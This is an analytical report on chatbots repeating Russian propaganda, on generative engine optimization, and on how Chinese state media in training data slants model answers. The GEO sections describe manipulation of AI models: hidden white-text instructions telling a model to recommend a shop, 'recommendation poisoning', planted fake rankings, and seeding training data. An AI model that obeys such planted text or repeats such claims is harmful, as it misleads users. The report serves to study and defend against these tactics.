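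The NewsGuard and Latvian figures are almost identical but measure different things. An answer that quoted Sputnik accurately would count only in the Latvian figure, and one that repeated a false story without naming a source would count only in NewsGuard's. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also counted citations. According to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026), it reported that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of answers about global conflicts, which makes a citation sound like an endorsement.

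Some headline figures are based on the number of chatbots rather than the number of answers. *Experiment* (2025), by the Baltic investigative journalism group Re:Baltica, found links to Kremlin-funded or Kremlin-aligned sites in answers from four of five chatbots. Each chatbot answered four questions and was counted if it gave even one such link. An Estonian audit of four Mistral models graded answers from one to five for balance and accuracy. bb.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026) reports that all four models scored below 40% at recognising Kremlin narratives, which is a grade rather than the share of answers that were false.

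Within a single audit, the wording of a question also changes how often answers cite state-linked sources. In the ISD test, state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. In the Latvian study, according to Defence24, 80% of answers about discrimination against Russian speakers cited a hostile-state source, compared with 56.7% of answers to a neutral question about minority-language rights. Wording may matter partly because the assistant puts the user's loaded terms into its search query and finds pages that use the same terms.

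None of these audits used a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots. They show how chatbots answer questions about selected Russian claims or disputed subjects, but AI companies have not released the data needed to tell how often people ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that the companies publish aggregate figures on chatbot use, which would help settle this.

### The estimate of half a million answers

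Without such data, the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to work out the exposure indirectly. It concludes that people in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" chatbot answers about Ukraine each month. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each country, multiply the population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, from a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute. Treat the result as the number of news visits a month.
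2. Multiply by Ukraine's share of searches, estimated with Google Trends.
3. Multiply by the average number of prompts in a chatbot visit, from a study by the Nielsen Norman Group.
4. Multiply by 18%, the share of answers in the ISD audit that cited Russian state-attributed sources.

The first step assumes that each person who uses chatbots for news does so once a month. Many presumably do so more often, and a weekly user would add over four times as much. But the calculation also counts small children by using the whole population, which pushes the estimate up. The Project's figures for Germany imply that 4% of people there use chatbots for news. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* quotes a global figure of 10% from the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, so usage could now be higher than the Project assumed, although a global average is a poor guide to one country.

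The second step is the least certain. Google Trends shows how popular search terms are relative to one another, not what share each has of all searches. The Project illustrates its method with an imaginary world in which people search for only two things. In the real world, leaving topics out of the comparison makes Ukraine's share look larger. The Project also left out related searches such as "Trump" or "war", which makes the share look smaller. People also may not ask chatbots about the same subjects they look up on Google.

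The German total of 126,710 Russian-influenced answers a month gives a rough check on these steps. If 18% of answers about Ukraine are Russian-influenced, that total implies about 700,000 answers about Ukraine a month. Four per cent of Germany's population is about 3.3 million people, so at one news visit each per month, there would be roughly 21 answers about Ukraine for every 100 visits. If each visit contained three prompts, about 7% of news visits would have to be entirely about Ukraine. That is possible but rather high for one subject more than three years into the war.

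The 18% figure comes from questions that ISD wrote, two-thirds of which were biased or malicious. Using the 11% rate for neutral questions would reduce the total to about 308,000. ISD also gave equal weight to the four chatbots it tested, although far more people use ChatGPT than DeepSeek. Since ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources, weighting by use would push the estimate back up.

The Project presents the calculation as a measure of how many "groomed outputs" people encounter, but the ISD audit counted any answer that cited a Russian state-attributed source. Many of these sources were openly state-run outlets such as RT. Only two links came from the Pravda network, so it appeared in at most two of 300 answers. At that rate, the calculation would give fewer than 19,000 answers a month in the EU. This underestimates grooming in general, because other covert operations also appeared in the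 sample, but it is the more relevant figure for the network on which the Project built its theory.

The Project calls its total a "conservative baseline", but several of its doubtful assumptions inflate the total. Half a million is a plausible order of magnitude for the number of answers about Ukraine that cite a Russian state-linked source. It isn't an estimate of how many people read or believed a false claim.

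### Blocking sources

The obvious defence is a blocklist, which keeps known propaganda sites out of a search tool's results. ISD recommends that companies either block Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly. Some of these sources are under EU sanctions, and ISD wants the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots.

GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Without the blocklist, 30 of 34 answers used the listed sites, and with it only one did. But the blocklist had no clear effect on whether answers agreed with the false claim. Ten did in one condition and 13 in the other, which is too small a difference to be meaningful in a sample of 34. If a larger test gave the same result, a blocklist would mainly reduce the sites' links and visibility, and users would still get the claim from other sources.

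NewsGuard had observed something similar in May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites. Sadeghi reports that they still repeated the false stories and cited other Russian propaganda sources for them. Pravda's operators can also register new domains faster than anyone can list them. A list of RT's own domains would likewise miss content from RT and its journalists on other sites. ISD found ChatGPT citing an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website, in answer to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. Grok quoted RT journalists' posts on X.

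A longer list would catch more propaganda but also remove useful material. Blocking the Russian foreign ministry would stop an assistant from repeating its propaganda, but also from checking what the ministry had announced. GDI argues that citing even a sanctioned site need not be a problem if the assistant names the source and says whether anyone else has confirmed the claim. Claude did this in its answer about Volnoye, but a user who read only the first sentence would have seen only the ministry's version.

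NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* describes two measures used together. The first lets a model cite only publishers that do not repeatedly publish false claims and have no part in foreign influence operations. The second checks each question and answer against a database of known false claims and gives the model NewsGuard's debunking of any it finds. This fills the data void instead of only removing what was in it. NewsGuard sells such data to AI companies, so an independent test would be more convincing. The database also can't help with a false story until somebody has investigated it.

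Publishing the fact-check openly would help assistants whose developers don't buy the database. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots do much better on these questions when their training data includes fact-checking articles. For new stories, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could warn when a query has few reliable results and pass that warning to the assistant. The assistant could also decline to answer. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions its search summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them and showed users the ordinary list of links.

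## How marketers write for AI search

Companies want AI assistants to use their pages for much the same reason propagandists do, and a trade called generative engine optimization (GEO) has grown up to help them. Its practices range from moving the answer to the top of a page to publishing a fake product ranking. The name comes from academics who wanted to help small websites. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) warned that AI search would answer people's questions without sending them to the sites that supplied the information. Their paper, which appeared at a conference in 2024, gave site owners a way to measure how much an answer used their work and some ways to increase that use.

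### The original experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 queries and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, then wrote an answer to each query from those five pages, with citations. For each test query, the researchers picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways, such as adding statistics or simplifying the language. They generated the answer again with each version and compared how visible the page was in each answer.

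In ordinary search, a page's visibility is its place in the list. In an AI answer, one page may supply most of the text while another supports half a sentence near the end. The researchers therefore counted the words in the sentences that cite a page, and gave less weight to later sentences because people are less likely to read them:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position ÷ N)) ÷ total words in the answer

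The sum covers the sentences that cite the page, and N is the number of sentences in the answer. If a sentence cites two pages, each gets half its words. Rescaling then makes the scores of all the cited pages add up to 100%.

Suppose someone asks why a hive might starve in February and gets a three-sentence answer. The first sentence cites the beekeeper's page, the second cites a shop that sells bee feed, and the third cites both.

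| Sentence | Words | Cites | Weight | Beekeeper's score | Shop's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Beekeeper | 0.717 | 8.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | Shop | 0.513 | 0 | 8.21 |
| 3 | 12 | Both | 0.368 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Total | 40 | | | 10.81 | 10.42 |

The shop leads by 55% to 45% on word count alone, but the beekeeper leads by 50.9% to 49.1% after weighting because her page comes first. The choice of weights can therefore decide which page wins, and the researchers based theirs on how people click on search results, not on how they read AI answers.

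An unedited page's visibility averaged 19.3%, close to the 20% that each of five equal pages would get. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, making the prose more fluent to 24.7%, and citing sources to 24.6%. A more authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%. Stuffing the page with words from the query, an old search optimisation trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

Adding quotations raised visibility by 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of the starting figure, which is the main source of the claim that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%. But the experiment began after the search was over, so it shows only that edits can help a page the model already has take up more of the answer. It did not test whether they help a search tool find the page. The researchers also tried some of the edits on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, where quotations raised visibility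 from 24.1% to 29.1%. Even there, they uploaded the pages as files instead of leaving Perplexity to find them, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026).

### What later studies found

Martinez surveyed 45 studies that were public by 14 July 2026. The survey's main point is that a page has to get through several stages to appear in an answer, and most GEO research tests only the late ones. It gives the probability of a citation as:

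P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

Suppose an assistant searches the web for 42% of questions about bees, finds the beekeeper's page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page half the time it finds it. Her page then appears in 2.1% of answers. If she edited the page so that the assistant was 40% more likely to cite it after finding it, that share would rise only to 2.9%. If the same edit also made the assistant 30% less likely to find the page, she would gain nothing.

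SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test system with 171,003 documents and its own search stage, measured this kind of loss when a model rewrote only the main text of a page. According to Martinez, pages appeared about 9% less often in the top 20 results, 16% less often in the top ten after a second round of ranking, and 6% less often in the final citations. If these are relative falls and only the top ten went to the model, the pages that got that far earned about 12% more citations than before (0.94 ÷ 0.84). Aggarwal and colleagues would have predicted that gain, but it was too small to offset the drop in how often pages reached the top ten.

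Fixed recipes have also done badly in other tests. C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tested various edits on product recommendations and on question answering in several subject areas. Only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject gave a significant improvement, all in product recommendations.

The two factors with the most consistent effect are how directly a page addresses the question and how early it comes among the pages the model receives. Writers can improve the first, but the second depends mostly on the search engine. Martinez therefore gives the conservative advice to write a relevant, verifiable page that crawlers can reach, and to measure retrieval and citation separately.

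Evidence that GEO brings in visitors is weaker still. In one study in the survey, a website optimised some of its pages and its total visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the pages it had left alone also grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. The study estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.82. When the analysis was repeated with false start dates as a check, however, an effect that large was not unusual enough to rule out chance (p = 0.16).

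Martinez concludes that editing a page an engine has already retrieved can change its answer, but that none of the 45 studies surveyed found a technique with a lasting effect across engines on whether they find a page or people click on it. The survey is a single-author preprint, and many of the studies in it have not been peer reviewed either. It is still a better guide than the 40% figure because it covers the stages that the original experiment left out.

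### Learning what an engine prefers

If fixed recipes fail, a marketer could try to learn each engine's preferences from its answers. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built a system called AutoGEO that does this in four steps:

1. Explain. For each query, a model writes an answer from five pages. AutoGEO picks the two pages with the largest difference in visibility and asks a language model to explain the difference.
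2. Extract. A language model condenses each explanation into short observations.
3. Merge. It combines tens of thousands of observations in batches, then combines the results, until there is a single list of rules.
4. Filter. It removes rules that are vague or seem spurious.

AutoGEO then gives the rules to a large model as instructions for rewriting pages. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite them at under 1% of the cost. In training, they rewarded it for making a page more visible, following the rules, and keeping the original's main points without contradicting them. They report that visibility improved by an average of 35.99% across three sets of queries, with no loss in the quality of the answers.

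The explanations in the first step are guesses. The more visible page may have answered the question better or come earlier in the input, and the explaining model could credit its headings instead. The improvement shows that the rules are useful as a set, even if some of the explanations are wrong. This result has the same limitation as the original experiment, since every model received five pages chosen in advance. Martinez reports that in SAGEO Arena, applying AutoGEO to a page's main text could cause larger losses than the simpler edits did.

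Wu and colleagues found that preferences differed between models and between subjects, and that rules learned from one model worked best on that model. This is awkward for site owners, who normally publish the same version of a page for all engines and cannot stop the engines from changing. Wu and colleagues suggest monitoring the engines and updating the rules continually.

Newer papers report further gains under similar conditions. *AgenticGEO* (2026) reports a visibility score of 25.48 with one open model, compared with 23.71 for AutoGEO. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos, 2026) describes a system that needs no list of likely questions. It identifies the subjects a page discusses, looks up related facts in a database, and adds the ones that are missing. Visibility rose by up to 15.9%, but pages still lost about one citation for every two gained,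 so the owner of a single page would be taking a real risk.

### Citations change from one run to the next

A page that does well in one answer may be missing from the next. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, gave four commercial AI search tools 32 German-language prompts on subjects such as running shoes and phone plans. They ran the prompts daily for about six weeks, then repeated each one up to ten times in quick succession. They compared answers using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two answers share divided by the number of different sources in the two combined. It is 1 when the source lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

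| Tool | Similarity of sources, same prompt within 24 hours | Share of each list repeated, if the lists are equally long |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.233 | 38% |
| Perplexity | 0.282 | 44% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.318 | 48% |
| Gemini | 0.505 | 67% |

The last column is calculated from the scores, which are easy to misread. A score of 0.35 means that about half the sources stay the same from one day to the next, but Schulte and colleagues take it to mean that 65% change. Two lists of ten sources with five in common score 0.33, because together they contain 15 different sources. Keeping about half the sources is still far less stable than marketers are used to from ordinary search.

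Similarity averaged 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days, depending on the subject, and was almost the same within 24 hours, at 0.32 to 0.43. Most of the variation therefore comes from randomness in the tools rather than news or changes to the web.

Tools differ from each other more. Martinez cites a study of 11,500 queries that compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini. The similarity of their sources was only 0.11 to 0.18, though all three are Google products.

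Brand names vary somewhat less than sources, and a company's existing reputation seems to matter a great deal. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 answers collected by Ranqo, a company that sells brand tracking. When Ranqo first tested them, household names such as Nike appeared in 73% of relevant answers, mid-sized brands in 44%, and small ones in 11%. The brands are not a random sample, but the choice of brands is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

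This makes it easy to sell a guarantee that means very little. Suppose a brand has a 30% chance of appearing in any one answer. If an agency runs the prompt ten times, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer to show the client. If it checks once before its work and once after, there is a 21% chance that the brand will be absent the first time and present the second, even if the work had no effect. Martinez suggests repeating each prompt seven or eight times as a starting point, a figure from Schulte and colleagues. He also suggests varying the wording and the date.

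According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft defines GEO in the Bing search guidelines it rewrote in February 2026, and warns that GEO does not guarantee citations. An honest agency can promise to publish pages or fix technical faults, but it can't promise what ChatGPT will recommend.

### When every competitor optimises

Most of the experiments above edit one page and leave the competing pages unchanged. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried editing all five pages at once. When every page added citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth became 115.1% more visible, while the top page became 30.3% less visible. They saw this as a way for small creators to compete with large companies.

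That is possible, but the percentages make the outcome look better than it is. The shares always add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if others lose it. The gains look larger than the losses because a page that starts with a small share can double it by taking a few points from a page with a large one. The fifth result may also belong to a large company.

C-SEO Bench tested this more systematically by varying how many competitors used the same edits. By Martinez's account, the gains shrank as more of them did so, until the contest was close to zero-sum. Each seller still has a reason to continue, as in an advertising arms race, because it would lose share if it stopped and the others didn't. Even when no seller gains, users may get better answers if every seller adds accurate prices and test results, but they get worse ones if every seller adds invented statistics.

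### Planted rankings and the rules against them

Firms that plant fake rankings or reviews have little reason to disclose doing so, so the clearest evidence of how companies write for AI assistants comes from those that describe their own methods.

Ranqo is one of them. Kumar explains that its software looks for questions that assistants never answer with the client's name, then proposes articles aimed at those questions. One program drafts the article, another rewrites it in a more natural voice, and a third scores pages and suggests edits. The articles include quotable statistics and a section of questions and answers, and Kumar describes them as "built to be cited by AI engines". This is seeding, though nothing in his account suggests that the articles are false. He acknowledges that Ranqo has not yet tested whether the articles increase citations.

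Kumar's data help explain why marketers are tempted to plant product rankings. Pages that rank the "best" products in a category received about 21% of all citations, more than any other format. About 78% of citations went to corporate websites, including those of the brands themselves and other companies in the same business. Someone who asks an assistant for the best accounting software may therefore get an answer based largely on what software companies have published.

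The Verge Today's *Google ai search spam policy* (2026) names biased "best-of" lists among the tactics people have used to influence AI search. Another is "recommendation poisoning", in which people give a model hidden or disguised instructions to remember a website as an authority.

BBC reporter Germain's hot dog ranking remains the best-known demonstration of how little work a false list can take. He writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that it took him 20 minutes. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the false claim, so not all assistants share the weakness.

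Germain had no competition for his subject, but researchers have also influenced answers about product categories, which are crowded. In an experiment that Martinez describes, text designed to manipulate models' preferences raised the rate at which commercial assistants recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages, so the result does not show how often such text would appear in an ordinary search.

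On 15 May 2026, Google changed its spam policies to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate the AI responses in Google Search. The policies had previously defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating search systems "into ranking content highly", according to Search Engine Land. PPC Land (2026) notes that Google was applying its existing rules to AI answers rather than creating new ones. A site that breaks the rules can fall in the rankings or disappear from the results.

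Several existing rules suit the new problem well. Google bans text invisible to visitors, and "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Its examples of such abuse include copying feeds and translating them automatically without adding much for users, which is a fair description of the Pravda network.

Google's rules on press releases are less strict. Google treats a link in a widely distributed release as spam if its purpose is to improve the ranking of the page it points to, unless the publisher marks it so that it carries no ranking credit. But a model can repeat a claim from a release that contains no links. Google also exempts press-release services from its policy against using another site's reputation to rank well. A company can therefore publish flattering claims about itself through such a service without breaking either rule, as long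 as it omits or marks any links meant to improve rankings. Doing so to manipulate AI answers would still break the general ban, but Google would have to establish that purpose.

Microsoft has had a rule against prompt injection since July 2024, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reported that offenders risked removal from Bing. The 2026 guidelines expand this rule into a full section and extend the rule on keyword stuffing to language engineered to trigger citations. They also advise site owners who want to be cited to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic, and put the essential information near the top. Writers who follow this advice are also writing to earn citations, so the text Microsoft permits differs from the text it forbids mainly in being useful to people as well.

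### Where honest optimisation ends

Martinez proposes a line that depends less on motive. An edit is legitimate if it passes four tests:

- It preserves the meaning of the page, so that the facts and qualifications remain true.
- Its statistics, reviews and references are real and possible to check.
- It informs the reader and contains no hidden commands to the model.
- It discloses any commercial interest and does not invent faults in competitors.

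If the beekeeper moves her advice on winter feeding to the top of the page, she passes all four. A page that uses white text on a white background to tell the model to recommend a shop fails the third. The hot dog ranking fails the second, even without hidden commands, because its contest never took place.

The GEO experiments do not always pass these tests. In the original paper, one rewrite added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. That statistic is new information, although the paper describes its examples as adding no substantial new information. A real site that published it without checking would fail the test of authenticity, and might also fail the test of meaning. AutoGEO's training rewards agreement with the original page, which is a reasonable safeguard for meaning but does not correct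 false claims in the original.

Disclosure is harder to apply, because an assistant's summary may leave it out. An accounting software company might rank its own product first and state at the top of the page that it makes the product. Visitors to the page can then judge how much to trust the list, but an assistant may repeat the ranking without the disclosure, leaving its user without that information. Similarly, in the Latvian election audit, answers based on Russian state media seldom named the outlet. A company can reduce the risk by disclosing its interest in the same sentence as the recommendation, but the assistant's developer decides what the user sees.

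The tests also judge one page at a time. A company could publish 500 accurate articles on 50 websites, each with a proper disclosure, and every one would pass. An assistant that retrieved several of them might still present one company's opinion as a consensus. Google's rules on scaled content and against creating multiple sites to hide an operation's scale cover some of this. Martinez's criteria need a fifth test, on whether apparently separate sources are independent.

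With that addition, the criteria are more useful than a rule based on whether the writer wants to influence a model. Nearly everyone who writes for search wants that, including people whose pages are accurate and helpful. Motive is also hard to prove, as the argument over the Pravda network's intentions shows, whereas anyone can check whether a contest took place or a statistic has a source.

### From search results to training data

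GEO works mostly through retrieval because it lets marketers see results quickly, edit the page and try again. Marketers who seed training data get no such feedback for months, and the brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues suggests instruction tuning may undo much of the effect.

Assistants also seem to search most often when the prompt is commercial. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, used data from the brand-tracking company Aiso and found that ChatGPT ran searches for 18 of 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of 55 informational ones. The sample is small, but a much larger set of 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models is consistent with this. When neither a brand nor its website appeared in the search, the models mentioned the brand 2.8% and 3.8% of the time. When they cited its website without having searched for the brand by name, the rates were 49.0%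 and 58.4%.

Well-known brands are more likely both to rank in a search and to appear in an answer, which could explain much of that difference. Tannenbaum therefore compared repeated runs of the same prompt for the same brand. The brand was still mentioned 40 to 49 percentage points more often in the runs that cited its website. This is fairly strong evidence that retrieval affects which brands are mentioned, although a model might cite a brand's website because it was already going to mention the brand.

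Training matters too, at least for established names. In another set of 160 ChatGPT answers, Tannenbaum found that well-known competitors appeared far more often than their websites did, including in answers with no citations. The models may have learned about these brands in training, though they could also have used sources that they didn't show. Even when a model recognises a product, it may rarely recommend it. In a study of 112 startups that Martinez cites, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions about their category.

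A page written for this month's search results can still end up in a later model's training data, because it stays on the open web where crawlers can find it. Its style may help it pass curation. The filter for Olmo 3 favours plain-language answers to questions, and GEO guides recommend direct statements and question-and-answer sections. Press releases have already entered training data, since DFRLab found that a Llama model could recite parts of several. None of the studies above measured how many GEO pages reach a finished training corpus.

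Search Engine Land's *Bing* reports that Microsoft now lets publishers opt out of AI training and AI search answers separately, while staying in Bing's ordinary results. Allowing training makes sense for a company that wants assistants to know its name, though a news publisher that wants payment for its archive has good reason to refuse.

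## State media written for people that enters training data

Governments publish a great deal of news to influence people, and web crawlers save it. Most of it is not seeding, because it was not written for language models. It is still a useful comparison because it is deliberate and coordinated, and web archives contain far more of it than text from any known seeding campaign.

The most thorough evidence concerns China. *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, reports six studies of "state-coordinated media", which is news that a government scripts or curates, including unlabeled copies that appear elsewhere. Waight, Yang and colleagues use this term instead of "propaganda" because people often use that word to attack media they oppose.

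Their sample combined 530,694 articles from Chinese newspapers with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. The newspaper articles were published between 2012 and 2022, and earlier research had traced them to scripts written by the central government. Some of them appeared in commercial newspapers.

### Official wording in the training corpus

In their first study, Waight and colleagues searched for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences the two shared, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The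 other assistant's figure was 95%.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The same method matched 0.13% to Chinese Wikipedia, about a twelfth as many. The paper also gives a ratio of 41 to 1, but that ratio excludes copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites.

The rate was much higher in political text. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, while documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The overall rate therefore understates the share of official wording in training data on the subjects the government cares about most.

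Only 12.2% of the matches came from a known government or news domain, though the true share is probably higher because the list of domains was incomplete. The other matches were spread very widely. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most matched documents shared only some passages with a state article. Waight and colleagues think the matches come mainly from the spread of standard official language across the Chinese web, and less often from direct copying from outlets required to carry the scripts. The 1.64% is therefore closer to a measure of how widely official wording has spread than to a count of propaganda articles.

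AI companies do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models could reproduce official text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases closely enough to count as memorised. These rates were at least as high as those for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

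The researchers tested whether official slogans are simply easy to guess by counting how many different ways each opening continued in CulturaX. Only 6% of the state phrases had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess. The standard for a match was fairly loose, though. One completion counted even though the model wrote that developing countries wanted to keep their own culture, where the original had their independence. The models could also reproduce some three-sentence passages that the researchers picked at random from widely reprinted articles, which is better evidence that the models trained on whole articles.

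### Further training on scripted news

A model can recite a slogan without giving more favourable answers about the government behind it. Testing that properly would require two copies of a commercial model, one trained with state media and one without. Waight and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

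- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX of similar length, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media

They then gave each version the same instruction tuning, almost all in English, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama model without the extra pretraining. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

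After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages also raised this share, but by less. At the end, the researchers asked each version whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it was. The version trained on unscripted news answered that China's system was a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

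Other answers fit the pattern less neatly. When asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the model trained on web pages answered that they were and that China had a multi-party electoral system, while the model trained on unscripted state news mentioned several unfair rules.

The comparison with unscripted news is the most important control, because it separates the effect of the government's scripts from the effect of training on more Chinese news. It is imperfect because the topic categories were as broad as "business and finance", and the two sets may have covered different events. Eddie Yang, one of the study's lead authors, argues in UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* that the changed answers suggest the added documents "are doing real work", which is hard to dispute within this experiment.

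It is much less certain whether the same articles have a comparable effect in a commercial model. The scripted news came at the end of pretraining, where text tends to have more influence, as it did in the experiment with false claims about the Australian bushfires. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to offset it. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction-tuning data into Chinese, and commercial assistants receive far more post-training than this. The overall result was the same with Llama 3.1, so it doesn't depend on one model. But the 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal.

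### The same question in Chinese and English

The extra training had its largest effect on answers in Chinese. It affected answers in Japanese more than those in Russian or Spanish, probably because Japanese shares many characters with Chinese. If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, they should therefore give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Comparing the same model's answers in two languages also rules out differences between companies as an explanation.

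In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare the two without knowing which came from the Chinese prompt. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions.

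The second figure is an average, and the results behind it varied. In a larger test with AI judges, several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese. The effect on answers about China was stronger in the larger models. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o did so 84.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

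The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real people had asked, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer websites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

By the researchers' estimate, only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the collection began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 29 people wanted information or an opinion, and 46 wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. A slanted answer can therefore reach people who never used the chatbot.

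Another possible explanation is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English, with or without state media. The Llama experiment addresses this only in part. It showed that scripted news has an additional effect but did not measure how much of the difference in commercial models comes from it. Comparing languages also can't establish which answer is more accurate, since English text has its own slants.

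Direct control over a developer seems to have a stronger effect than control over the media. The researchers compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a company under Chinese regulation, in both languages. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In their last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Denmark, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. A language like Arabic would have been less useful because many governments publish in it. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's politics, in its own language and in English, using nearly 5,000 prompts in all.

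The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its own language favoured its government, institutions and leaders, compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or less so. The researchers measured press freedom with an index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders, and five other measures gave similar results. The results were also mostly similar when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

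The most useful check was to ask models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern generally did not appear in those answers, which suggests that models are not simply more positive about everything in Turkmen or Vietnamese. They were, however, somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of countries with little press freedom.

All four models are now old, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes a later audit of GPT-5.5 across 38 countries that found the same relationship. The relationship therefore does not appear to be limited to older models.

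This remains a correlation. The researchers did not measure how much state-coordinated text the training data contained in each of the 37 languages, and countries with a controlled press differ from Denmark in many other ways. They write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and that each finding could have a more innocent explanation, but they argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative.

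That is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the influence, but the studies don't establish its size. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to "expect your chatbot to parrot propaganda", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The audits measured which of two answers was more favourable, and the more favourable one can still be critical, or accurate.

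### What censors and publishers leave out

A government can also influence a corpus by keeping text out of it. Waight and colleagues describe two powers, censorship, which removes criticism, and coordination, which adds official text. Either could produce the pattern in the 37 countries. A free press publishes a lot of criticism of its own government, so a model trained on that country's language has more critical text to learn from.

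In the Llama experiment, even training on general Chinese web pages, which excluded text resembling state-coordinated media, made the model's answers more favourable to the government. Some of those pages may reflect sincere support, and others may be favourable because censors had deleted the criticism. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it suggests that removing every scripted article would still leave a slanted corpus, because filtering can't restore articles that censors deleted or that people were afraid to write.

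Independent publishers create a different gap when they block crawlers. In WorldStateMedia, an October 2026 dataset by Li and colleagues, the government-controlled share of state and public media pages in English crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to this blocking. An earlier jump, in 2016, happened because the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady.

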